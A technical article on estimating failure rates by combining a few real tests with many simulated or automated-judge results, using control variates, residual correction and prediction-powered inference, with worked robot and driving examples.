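# Combining simulated and real tests to estimate risk: control variates and residual correction

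## The estimation problem: few real tests and many simulated ones

Control variates and residual correction are statistical techniques for estimating the average of an expensive measurement by combining a small number of those measurements with many cheaper, less trustworthy ones. Engineers use them to estimate how often a robot fails at a task, or how closely a self-driving car passes other vehicles, from a modest number of physical tests and a much larger number of simulated ones. The same techniques apply when human graders score a few hundred of a language model's answers and an automated judge scores many thousands. In each case, the evaluator wants to know the average of the expensive measurement and uses the cheaper one, called the *proxy*, only to estimate that average more precisely.

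Suppose an evaluator wants to know the share of scenarios in which a table-clearing robot arm fails, and can run 200 real tests and 10,000 simulated ones. Each scenario is one table with particular objects, positions and lighting. Two hundred real tests is a lot for this field. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number in a research study at 20 to 40, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses at most 100. Somebody has to reset the table and record the result after every real trial, and one robot can do only one trial at a time. Once somebody has built the simulator, a simulated run takes little more than computer time.

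### What each kind of test can show alone

$Y$ is the real outcome in a scenario, 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds, and $G$ is the simulated outcome in the same scenario. The real failure probability, $\theta$, is the mean of $Y$ over the mix of scenarios the robot will meet (the *target distribution*). Suppose $\theta$ is 30% and the simulated robot fails in 22% of the same mix, but the evaluator knows neither number.

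The obvious estimate of $\theta$ is the share of failures in the 200 real tests. It is *unbiased*: if the evaluator could repeat the whole exercise many times with fresh random scenarios, the estimates would average out at 30%. Any single estimate will still miss, because 200 scenarios are a lottery and some draws contain more hard tables than others. The size of the miss depends on the *variance* of the outcomes, which is the average squared distance of $Y$ from its mean. For an outcome that is always 0 or 1 the variance is $\theta(1-\theta)$, here 0.21. When $n$ tests are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one test divided by $n$, a standard result that Zhang (2020), in *Modern Monte Carlo Methods for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation*, takes as the starting point for every improvement on plain averaging. The square root of that quantity is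 the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\sqrt{0.21/200} \approx 0.032$$

So the evaluator should expect to be off by about 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 24% to 36%. That is too wide for the evaluator to tell whether the robot fails a quarter or a third of the time.

The error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many tests. Kahn and Mann (1957) pointed out in *Monte Carlo*, a draft RAND Corporation chapter on estimating by random sampling, that cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many trials. For the table-clearing robot, cutting the error from 3.2 points to 0.32 would take 20,000 real tests.

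With 10,000 simulated runs, by contrast, the standard error is about 0.4 points, but the simulated average converges on 22%, which is 8 points away from the real failure probability. This gap is the *bias* of the simulator, and running more simulations doesn't shrink it. Badithela and colleagues list the usual causes for robot arms: unrealistic lighting and object textures, badly modeled contact physics, and friction coefficients that nobody measured. If the evaluator computed an interval from the simulated runs alone, it would be narrow, from about 21% to 23%, and the true value would lie far outside it.

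A biased simulator can still be more accurate than a small number of real tests. With only 20 real tests the standard error is about 10 points, so in this example the simulator's 22%, which is off by 8 points, would typically be closer to the truth than the real average. It takes about 33 real tests to bring the standard error down to 8 points. Statisticians have long accepted some bias in return for less variable results in some circumstances. Yates (1946), in *A Review of Recent Statistical Developments in Sampling and Sampling Surveys*, allowed that a surveyor might tolerate some risk of bias for this reason, especially when the survey recurs and the changes matter more than the levels. But the evaluator of a new robot can't know whether the bias is 8 points or 25 without testing the real robot, and the results of those tests can also be used to correct the simulator.

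### Measuring the simulator's error and subtracting it

The central idea is to simulate many scenarios, measure the simulator's error on the few that also have real outcomes, and subtract that error from the simulated average. The evaluator therefore also simulates the 200 real scenarios, which makes each a *paired test*. The other 10,000 scenarios are only simulated.

Suppose the real robot fails in 62 of the 200 paired tests (31%) and the simulated robot fails in 46 (23%). The simulator's failure rate is 8 points too low on these tests. Its failure rate over the 10,000 simulation-only runs is 22%, so adding 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 30%.

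The evaluator can also reach the same estimate by starting from the real average, 31%. The simulated robot failed in 23% of the paired scenarios and 22% of the much larger set, which suggests that the 200 real tests happened to fall on slightly hard tables, so the evaluator subtracts one percentage point. Either way, the estimate in percent is $22 + (31 - 23) = 31 - (23 - 22) = 30$. The method is usually called *residual correction* when the real tests are seen as correcting the simulation (a residual is the real outcome minus the simulated one), and *control variate* when the simulation is seen as correcting for an unlucky draw of real tests.

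The estimate improves because the residuals vary less than the outcomes do. Suppose that in 200 paired tests, both robots failed in 42, only the real one in 20, only the simulated one in 4, and neither in 134. The residual is then zero in 176 of the tests. The average of a quantity that is nearly always zero takes fewer tests to estimate than the average of one that is 0 about two-thirds of the time and 1 the rest. Here the standard error falls from a little over 3 percentage points to about 2.4, which is a useful but modest gain.

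Its size depends on the *correlation* between $Y$ and $G$, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two rise and fall together from one scenario to the next. In the example it is about 0.7. Correlation differs from accuracy. A driving simulator that reports every gap to the next car as half a metre too wide is biased but perfectly correlated with the real tests, and the correction removes its bias completely. A simulated robot that fails in exactly 30% of scenarios, but on tables unrelated to those where the real robot fails, has no bias and is useless for this purpose. Correlations vary widely among real simulators. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations above 0.9 between a driving simulator and logged real drives for the distance to the nearest vehicle and for the drift from the lane centre. For a four-legged robot that had to follow velocity commands,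 it reports a correlation of 0.07 from 200 paired tests.

Badithela and colleagues cite several studies in which simulation ranks robot policies (the control programs that the robots run) in the same order as real tests do. These rankings compare average results, but the correction depends on how well simulated and real results match on each table. A simulator can rank five policies correctly and still show failures on the wrong tables.

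The simulator's error can also differ between policies, so each policy needs its own correction. Suppose that the simulator understates the failures of an old policy by 8 points and those of a new policy by 2. If an evaluator pools the paired tests of both and applies one correction, the estimated difference between the policies will be wrong by 6 points, because the shared correction cancels out of the comparison. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, derives this bias for randomised trials in which a machine scores the outcomes, and shows that collecting more labelled cases does not reduce it.

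### One idea under several names

Researchers in at least five fields arrived at this correction, mostly for problems unrelated to robots, and the literature is still divided by the different names they gave it.

Survey statisticians had a version of this method by January 1946, when Yates described to the Royal Statistical Society how to adjust a sample mean when the surveyor knows the population mean of a related quantity. The surveyor subtracts the sample mean of the related quantity from its population mean, multiplies the difference by a regression coefficient, and adds the result to the sample mean of interest. This is the "unlucky draw" reading of the robot example, and Yates already called the related quantity a "control variate". He also thought it was usually better to use such knowledge when choosing the sample than to adjust afterwards. A history in the *Proceedings of the 2017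 Winter Simulation Conference* traces control variates to a 1954 paper by Fieller and Hartley, so the term seems to be older in surveys than in the simulation literature that made it familiar.

That literature grew out of Monte Carlo computation, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random trials on a computer. *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (Kahn and Marshall, 1953) discusses three ways to get the same accuracy from fewer trials, including correlation of samples. Kahn and Mann list "correlation and regression" among seven such techniques. They also note that a Monte Carlo experimenter, unlike an agriculturist, can produce a green-eyed pig with curly hair and six toes whenever one is wanted. Someone evaluating robots has both a simulator, which can produce any scenario on demand, and a physical laboratory, which cannot.

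The textbook control variate has a mean that is known exactly, but with a simulator that mean must be estimated from $N$ runs. Surveyors also had a design for this case, called two-phase or double sampling. They measure the easier variable on a large first sample, then the harder one on a small subsample. Subtracting a prediction from each outcome, without a regression coefficient, gives the *difference estimator*, which Mozer traces to Cassel and colleagues in 1976. The version with a coefficient is the *generalised regression estimator*.

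Statisticians who work on missing data and causal inference treat the 10,000 simulation-only scenarios as cases whose real outcome is missing. Their *doubly robust* estimators combine a prediction of each missing outcome with the probability that a case's outcome is observed, and in large samples they give the right answer if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. An evaluator who picks the paired tests at random knows these probabilities exactly, so the result is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) connects the correction to 1994 work by Robins and colleagues, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) treats it as a special case of the estimator that Bang and Robins discussed in 2005. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) shows that this estimator is itself a control variate, built from the random indicators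 of which cases entered the sample.

Engineers met this estimation problem in their own computations. An aerodynamicist may have a detailed flow model that takes very long to run and a crude one that is quick. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes the common strategy as using the crude model for speed while still running the detailed one to guarantee accuracy. Zhang credits the multilevel form of the method, which combines several models of increasing accuracy, to Heinrich (1998) and Giles (2008), and the more general multifidelity form to work by Ng, Willcox, Peherstorfer and others between 2014 and 2016. In most of that work a detailed computer model is treated as the truth, but the arithmetic is the same if a physical test takes its place.

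The newest name is *prediction-powered inference*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) considers a scientist who has a small set of laboratory measurements and a machine-learning model that can easily predict outcomes, as such models now do for protein structures. Treating the predictions as data risks a wrong answer, but ignoring them wastes information. The paper's method uses the measured cases to estimate the error of the predictions, which it calls the "rectifier", and adjusts for it. Mozer complains that the literature after this paper has not fully acknowledged that the core estimators are decades old. That criticism is fair for much of the later work but less so for the original paper, which states that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a general recipe that also covers medians, other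 quantiles and regression coefficients, makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, and gives valid intervals.

Mozer also identifies a difference that goes beyond terminology. A survey statistician usually asks about a fixed, finite population, whereas prediction-powered inference treats all the cases as draws from an unlimited one. If the evaluator is interested only in 10,000 particular tables and has simulated every one of them, the simulated average has no sampling error. If the evaluator is interested in tables in general, those 10,000 are also a sample and add sampling error, but this is only 0.4 points and hardly matters next to the other error of 2.4 points.

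In 2025, Luo and colleagues brought the idea to robotics using control variates, and Badithela and colleagues did so using prediction-powered inference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to fine manipulation, using simulated scenes that its pipeline reconstructs from real ones. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the method to surveys, as Yates did, using a small human survey to correct a large set of machine predictions.

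### Average metrics and rare failures

An *average metric* is a mean that many of the feasible real tests provide information about. A failure rate of 30% is one example, since the evaluator can expect about 60 failures in 200 real tests. The mean distance to the nearest vehicle is another, since every drive contributes a distance. A *rare failure* is an event so improbable that the feasible real tests are likely to show few cases or none. If the robot arm injures somebody in one scenario out of 10,000, there is a 98% chance that 200 real tests will include no injury.

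The probability of a rare event, such as an injury, is also an average, the mean of an outcome that is 0 or 1, so the same formulas apply to it as to any average metric. Whether an event counts as rare depends on the number of tests. A failure rate of 1% is rare with 200 tests, because the expected number of failures is only two and there is about a 13% chance of seeing none. The same rate can be treated as an ordinary average metric with 20,000 tests.

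When a probability is tiny, though, the natural way to measure error is as a percentage of the probability itself, as Kahn and Mann did. With 200 tests, the standard error is 11% of the true value for the 30% failure rate, but about 700% for the one-in-10,000 injury. Reducing that 700% to 11% with real tests alone would take about 860,000 tests.

Help from a simulator would be most valuable in these cases, but Luo and colleagues do not promise it. They call measuring such tail events critical to validating a system, but say it is not the focus of their work, which concerns means over ordinary conditions. Their caution is justified, because the correction that reduces the standard error by a quarter at a failure rate of 30% can leave it almost unchanged when failures are rare.

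## Computing the corrected estimate

In the table-clearing example, the simulated robot failed one percentage point more often on the 200 paired tables than on the 10,000 others, and the evaluator subtracted that full point from the real average. Simulated failures predict real ones imperfectly, so a surplus of simulated failures usually comes with a smaller surplus of real ones, and subtracting only part of the point tends to give a better estimate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much to subtract. A few lines of algebra give its best value and the most a simulator can contribute to the estimate.

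### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Three averages go into the estimate. $\bar{Y}$ is the average real outcome over the $n$ paired tests, $\bar{G}_{\text{pair}}$ is the average proxy over the same tests, and $\bar{G}_{\text{sim}}$ is the average proxy over the $N$ simulation-only runs. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}_\beta = \bar{Y} - \beta\,(\bar{G}_{\text{pair}} - \bar{G}_{\text{sim}})$$

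With $\beta = 0$ the evaluator ignores the simulator. With $\beta = 1$ this is the plain residual correction of the earlier example.

Suppose the evaluator draws all the scenarios, paired and simulation-only, at random from the target distribution. The expected value of $\bar{Y}$ is then $\theta$. Let $\gamma$ be the simulated robot's failure rate over the same distribution. Both proxy averages are estimates of $\gamma$, so the expected value of the whole expression is

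$$\theta - \beta\,(\gamma - \gamma) = \theta$$

Since $\gamma$ has dropped out, the simulator's bias has no effect. The estimate would be unbiased whether the simulated robot failed on 22% of tables or 90%. The same holds for any value of $\beta$ that the evaluator fixes in advance. In practice, most evaluators compute $\beta$ from the same paired tests, which adds a slight bias. Luo and colleagues call this bias very small, and Iyanda and Arief (2026) put it on the order of $1/n$ in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*.

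The cancellation works only if the two proxy averages have the same expected value. If the simulation-only tables came from an easier mix, on which the simulated robot fails 18% of the time instead of 22%, the bracket would average 4 points instead of zero. The estimate would be too low by $4\beta$ points, and more runs would not remove this bias.

### The variance and the best coefficient

Any fixed $\beta$ gives an unbiased estimate, so the evaluator is free to pick the value that makes the variance smallest. Grouping the terms by where they come from makes the variance easy to find:

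$$\hat{\theta}_\beta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - \beta G_i)}_{\text{paired tests}} + \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}G'_j}_{\text{simulation-only runs}}$$

Here $G'_j$ is the proxy in the $j$-th simulation-only run. The two sums use separate scenarios and are therefore independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_\beta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - \beta G)}{n} + \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{N}$$

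To expand the first term we need the *covariance* of $Y$ and $G$, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two rise and fall together. Dividing it by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation $\rho$. The expansion is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_\beta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n} - \frac{2\beta}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) + \beta^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

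The first term is the variance of the real tests alone. The second is the reduction in variance from using the proxy, which grows in proportion to $\beta$. The third is the part of the proxy's own sampling noise that enters the estimate, which grows with $\beta^2$. When $\beta$ is small, $\beta^2$ is much smaller, so giving any positively correlated proxy a small weight reduces the variance, but a large weight may not.

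Plotted against $\beta$, the variance is a U-shaped curve. Setting its derivative to zero gives the bottom of the curve,

$$\beta^* = \frac{N}{n+N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

and putting this value back into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_{\beta^*}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Luo and colleagues prove both results. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) derive the same coefficient in *PPI++*, a refinement of prediction-powered inference. They call the coefficient $\lambda$ and call choosing its value *power tuning*.

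The fraction $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$ is the slope of the regression line that predicts the real outcome from the proxy, which is why surveyors called it a regression coefficient. The factor $N/(n+N)$ shrinks the coefficient towards zero because the simulation-only average is itself an estimate. With 200 pairs and 10,000 further simulation runs, the factor is 0.98 and hardly matters, but with 200 of each it is 0.5, which halves the coefficient.

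The tuned coefficient also converts units. An automated judge may mark answers out of 100 while human graders record only pass or fail, and the coefficient shrinks the judge's marks to the right scale without separate calibration. A driving simulator that halves every gap to the next car needs a coefficient near 2. The coefficient can also be negative. A proxy that goes down when the real outcome goes up is as useful as one that goes up with it, since only $\rho^2$ enters the variance. An evaluator who finds a strongly negative coefficient should first check whether someone has swapped the codes for success and failure. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the coefficient as a constant between 0 and 1, but that restriction is unnecessary when estimating a mean.

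### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose the evaluator now tests a second policy on 200 paired tables, with these results:

| | Simulated robot fails | Simulated robot succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot fails | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Real robot succeeds | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In the 10,000 simulation-only runs, the simulated robot fails 22% of the time.

The real tests alone give an estimate of $60/200 = 0.300$, with the same standard error as in the earlier example, 0.032.

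For plain residual correction, the evaluator compares the simulated failure rate on the paired tables, 0.250, with the 0.220 in the larger set. The paired tables look harder than usual by 0.030, and subtracting all of it gives 0.270. The residual $Y - G$ is $+1$ on 20 tables, $-1$ on 10 and zero on the other 170. Its mean is 0.05 and its variance is $0.15 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475$, so the standard error is

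$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1475}{200} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{10{,}000}} = 0.027$$

The tuned version needs the covariance. For outcomes that are 0 or 1, this is the share of tables on which both robots fail minus the product of the two failure rates:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) = 0.200 - 0.300 \times 0.250 = 0.125$$

The variance of $G$ on the pairs is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, so the slope is 0.667 and the best coefficient is $0.98 \times 0.667$, or about 0.65. The estimate is then $0.300 - 0.65 \times 0.030 = 0.280$. The squared correlation is

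$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.125^2}{0.21 \times 0.1875} = 0.40$$

and the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.21/200)(1 - 0.98 \times 0.40)} = 0.025$.

The full correction is too large because the simulated robot's result only partly predicts the real robot's. The real robot fails on 80% of the tables where the simulated robot fails (40 of 50) and on 13% of the tables where the simulated robot succeeds (20 of 150). Replacing a table where the simulated robot succeeds with one where it fails therefore raises the expected number of real failures by $0.80 - 0.13 = 0.67$, not by 1. A surplus of 3 points in simulated failures suggests a surplus of about 2 points in real ones, so the evaluator should subtract about 2.

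The evaluator can also get 0.280 without computing a coefficient. The simulated robot fails on 22.06% of all 10,200 simulated tables and succeeds on 77.94%. Weighting the real failure rates for those two groups by their shares gives $0.2206 \times 0.80 + 0.7794 \times 0.133 = 0.280$. Survey statisticians call this *post-stratification*, which means sorting the sample into groups and then reweighting the groups to their true sizes. With a pass-or-fail proxy and the coefficient computed from the pairs, the two calculations are algebraically identical. This is perhaps the easiest way to explain the tuned estimate to somebody who distrusts the formula.

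We can measure the gain by how many real tests alone would give the same standard error. Dividing 200 by $1 - 0.98 \times 0.397$ gives about 327. The 10,000 simulated runs, together with the simulations of the paired tables, therefore reduced the standard error as much as about 127 extra real tests would have. Plain residual correction was equivalent to about 78 extra real tests.

Luo and colleagues turn the question round and ask how many paired tests, $n_p$, would match a given number $n_r$ of real tests alone. Setting the two variances equal gives a quadratic equation, whose solution is

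$$n_p = \frac{-(N - n_r) + \sqrt{(N-n_r)^2 + 4 n_r N (1-\rho^2)}}{2}$$

With $\rho^2 = 0.397$ and 10,000 simulation-only runs, 122 paired tests do the work of 200 unpaired ones.

Software may report a slightly different coefficient for the same data, depending on which results it uses to estimate the variance of the proxy. Iyanda and Arief estimate both the covariance and the variance from the pairs. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic estimate the covariance from the pairs but the variance from every simulated result. The simulated robot fails less often in this larger set, so the variance is 0.172 instead of 0.1875, the coefficient 0.71 instead of 0.65, and the estimate 0.279 instead of 0.280. The choice hardly affects precision here because the curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. A coefficient that is off by 0.06 raises the estimate's variance by about half a percent, while setting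 $\beta = 1$, which is off by 0.35, raises it by 18%.

### When plain residual correction makes things worse

In this example the plain correction was less precise than the tuned one but more precise than the real tests alone. It does not always improve on the real tests. When $N$ is large, its variance is approximately the variance of the residual $Y - G$ divided by $n$, so it helps only if $Y - G$ varies less than $Y$. The exact condition follows from the U-shaped variance curve, which is symmetric about $\beta^*$. The variance equals the real-only value at $\beta = 0$ and again at $\beta = 2\beta^*$, so setting $\beta = 1$ helps only when $\beta^*$ is above one half.

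If the real and simulated outcomes have the same variance and $N$ is large, the best coefficient is $\rho$, and plain correction improves on the real tests alone only if the correlation is above 0.5. Many simulators that seem good fall below this. Suppose that the real and simulated robots each fail on 60 of 200 tables and share 31 of those failures. The simulator then predicts about half of the real failures, compared with 18 expected by chance. But the residual is nonzero on 58 tables, and the correlation is only 0.31. If the simulated failure rate in the larger set is also 30%, plain correction gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the real tests alone. Even with thousands of simulations, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from 143 real tests. With a tuned coefficient of 0.30, the same data give an estimate as precise as one from 221 real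 tests.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic demonstrated this on artificial data. They drew outcomes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and made predictions by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2, with 10,000 predictions available for unlabelled cases. At the middle noise level, the residual has variance 1, the same as the outcome, so plain correction gives no improvement over labelled data alone. But the squared correlation is 0.5, so a tuned coefficient near 0.5 can remove almost half of the variance. Averaged over 100 trials, the tuned intervals were much narrower than both the plain intervals and those from labelled data alone. At the highest noise level, the residual has variance 4, which should make the plain intervals about twice as wide as those from labelled data alone, while the tuned intervals stayed close to the labelled-data ones. At the lowest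 noise level, tuning made almost no difference.

Plain correction can also do badly when there are too few simulation-only runs, even if the proxy is good. An experiment by the same researchers used 1,596 regions of the Amazon with known deforestation outcomes and machine predictions from satellite images, treating $n$ of the regions as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. As $n$ grew, fewer unlabelled regions remained, so $\mathrm{Var}(G)/N$ grew. Plain correction eventually did worse than using the labelled regions alone, while the tuned version did better than both. In a second dataset, of about 1.36 million galaxies, the classifier was very accurate and unlabelled images were plentiful, so the plain and tuned results were nearly identical.

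Tuning therefore loses little when the proxy is excellent and protects the evaluator when it isn't. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses tuning for this reason, noting that the ordinary correction removes the bias of a language model's measurements without guaranteeing a gain in efficiency. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses it to combine human labels with an automated rater's, and cites the guarantee that the resulting interval is never wider than the one from human labels alone. This guarantee holds in large samples, where the estimated coefficient is close to the best one. A coefficient computed from very few pairs can be far from it.

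### The same estimator in different literatures

Iyanda and Arief state that three methods are the same: the control variate with an estimated mean, the two-model version of multifidelity Monte Carlo, and prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight. The papers look different because they use different symbols and because some include the paired tests in the large proxy average and others don't.

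Peherstorfer and colleagues include them. They run the cheap model on all $n + N$ inputs, average everything, and give the best coefficient as $\rho$ times the ratio of the two standard deviations. That equals $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, without the factor $N/(n+N)$. The factor hasn't vanished, though. If $\bar{G}_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all the simulated results, then

$$\bar{G}_{\text{pair}} - \bar{G}_{\text{all}} = \frac{N}{n+N}\,(\bar{G}_{\text{pair}} - \bar{G}_{\text{sim}})$$

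Including the pairs shrinks the difference by exactly the amount by which the other version shrinks the coefficient, and the two estimates agree.

An evaluator who takes the coefficient from one paper and the average from another can lose much of the variance reduction. This mismatch is harmless when $N$ is fifty times $n$. But when there are as many simulation-only runs as pairs, applying the full slope to the separate average means using exactly twice the best coefficient. The variance is then the same as that of the real-only estimate, so the entire gain disappears.

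The same identity explains a small difference between two versions of SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues. Both apply the plain correction. The two-stage version averages the simulation-only runs separately, as the original prediction-powered inference does. The main version averages all the simulated results, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = N/(n+N)$. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, a standard doubly robust estimator from the missing-data literature, also uses this value. This choice of $\beta$ adjusts for a small number of simulated runs but not for how well the simulator tracks reality, so the estimate can still be worse than one from the real tests alone.

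The table below applies each version to the 200 pairs.

| Version | $\beta$ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent real tests | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests alone | 0 | 0.300 | 0.032 | 200 | the usual baseline |
| Plain correction, separate average | 1 | 0.270 | 0.027 | 278 | Angelopoulos and colleagues; Badithela and colleagues (two-stage) |
| Plain correction, pooled average | 0.98 | 0.271 | 0.027 | 282 | Badithela and colleagues (main version) |
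| Tuned | 0.65 | 0.280 | 0.025 | 327 | Luo and colleagues; Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic; Peherstorfer and colleagues; Iyanda and Arief |

### What a given correlation is worth

Once the evaluator tunes the coefficient, only three numbers determine the proportional gain: $n$, $N$ and $\rho$. With 200 paired tests and 10,000 simulation-only runs, and a failure rate of 30% for the standard errors, the formula gives:

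| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance removed | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent real tests | Equivalent real tests with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 3.1 | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.8 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 48% | 2.3 | 385 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 79% | 1.5 | 971 | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 1.1 | 1,736 | 2,051 |

A moderate correlation reduces the standard error only slightly. With a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would be pleased to report for a new simulator, 10,000 simulated runs lower the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.8, as much as 65 more real tests would. The share of the variance removed is about the square of the correlation, or 25%, and because the standard error is the square root of the variance, the interval narrows by only 13%. Halving the standard error requires a correlation of about 0.87.

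Small improvements in correlation matter more when the correlation is already high. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 is worth 46 real tests, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 is worth 765. A team with a good simulator may therefore gain more from improving it than a team with a poor one, at least until the poor simulator's correlation is well above 0.5.

The last column shows the limit as $N$ grows. The factor $N/(n+N)$ approaches 1 and the variance approaches $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. This remaining variance comes from the part of the real outcome that no straight-line prediction from the proxy can explain, and only further real tests can average it out. In the 200-pair example, where $\rho^2$ is 0.40, the first 200 simulation-only runs raise the equivalent number of real tests to about 250. With 1,000 runs it is 299, with 10,000 it is 327, and the limit is 332. Iyanda and Arief use the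 limiting factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ as a rule of thumb for the saving, which is accurate when simulated runs greatly outnumber real ones.

When simulation-only runs don't far outnumber paired tests, the number of runs can limit the variance reduction more than the simulator's accuracy does. In one of their driving experiments, Luo and colleagues had $n = 138$ paired intersection events and $N = 781$ simulation-only ones, so $N/(n+N)$ was 0.85, and even a perfect simulator could have removed at most 85% of the variance. They report removing 82.9% for the distance to the nearest vehicle, so more simulation runs would have helped, but a better simulator would have made little difference.

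The bottom rows of the table can also be unattainable when outcomes are pass-or-fail. If the real and simulated failure rates differ, the correlation can't reach 1, because some tables must count as failures for one robot and successes for the other. With a real failure rate of 30% and a simulated rate of 22%, the highest possible correlation is 0.81, and reaching it would require the real robot to fail on every table where the simulated one did. Continuous measurements such as distances don't have this ceiling. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the simulator's bias therefore limits how precise the corrected estimate can be, even though it cannot bias that estimate.

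An evaluator with several proxies, such as two simulators, can use them together. Luo and colleagues write the estimator with a coefficient for each proxy, and $\rho^2$ becomes the share of the variance of $Y$ that the best linear combination of the proxies explains. Peherstorfer and colleagues also let each proxy have its own number of runs. They stress that a proxy's contribution depends on which others are already in use. Suppose two simulators each have a correlation of 0.7 with the real outcome. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, adding the second raises the equivalent number of real tests only from 385 to 405, because it mostly repeats the information in the first. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, the number rises to 556.

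## Choosing scenarios, pairing tests and dividing the budget

The correction assumes that, apart from chance, the simulator's average error on the paired tests equals its average error over the whole target distribution. Drawing the paired tests at random from that distribution guarantees this in theory. In practice, people pick the scenarios, patch the software and adjust the simulator, and each of these can make the two averages differ.

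### Conditions for a valid estimate

| Condition | How it usually breaks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tests and simulation-only runs come from the same target distribution | The team tests in its own laboratory but simulates scenes from a public collection | The two simulated averages differ for reasons other than luck |
| The evaluator picks real tests at random, or with known probabilities | Test drivers go where something interesting may happen | The correction reflects the simulator's error on unusual scenarios |
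| The system and the simulator stay the same throughout | A developer patches the policy halfway through | The correction mixes the errors for two different systems |
| Nobody tuned the simulator on the pairs that supply the correction | Engineers adjust it until it reproduces those results | The simulator is more accurate on the pairs than elsewhere |
| Tests are independent | Several trials share one table or one drive | The estimate is still unbiased, but its calculated standard error is too small |

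A mid-programme patch has the same effect as pooling the pairs of two policies, but it is easy to overlook because each pair is still correct. If the simulator's error is 8 points before the patch and 2 points after it, and half of the paired tests fall on each side, the correction is about 5 points. If the simulation-only runs use the new version, the estimate will be about 3 points too high.

Tuning the simulator on the paired tests can do more damage. Suppose engineers fit the friction and weight of every object in the 200 paired tests until the simulated robot fails on exactly the same tables as the real one. All the residuals are then zero, so the correction is zero and the evaluator calculates a very small standard error. On the 10,000 other tables, whose objects nobody has fitted, the simulator still understates failures by 8 points, and so does the estimate. Tuning on other data avoids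 this problem. Iyanda and Arief, for example, train their predictor on runs they leave out of the final estimate. Some tuning needs no real outcomes. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until their policy performed as well as possible in simulation.

Tests that share a table or a drive partly repeat each other. Suppose the 200 tests are five trials on each of 40 tables, and differences between tables account for half the variance of the outcome. The standard formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1 + (5-1) \times 0.5 = 3$, so the 200 tests give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.5 points instead of 3.2. The simplest remedy is to treat each table as a single observation. Badithela and colleagues did this for one of their policies, averaging five trials per object into a single outcome.

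### When the paired tests have too much rain

Choosing the wrong mix of scenarios is probably the commonest violation. Suppose a driving simulator understates failures by 10 points in rain and by 2 points in dry weather. The vehicle will spend 20% of its time in rain, so over the target distribution the simulator understates failures by

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6 \text{ points}$$

But the test team finds rain interesting, and 60% of its paired drives are wet. The correction it measures is

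$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8 \text{ points}$$

The corrected estimate is 3.2 points too high. More simulation-only runs won't reduce this error, because they only improve the estimate of the simulated average, which was already right. More paired tests won't reduce it either if 60% of them are wet.

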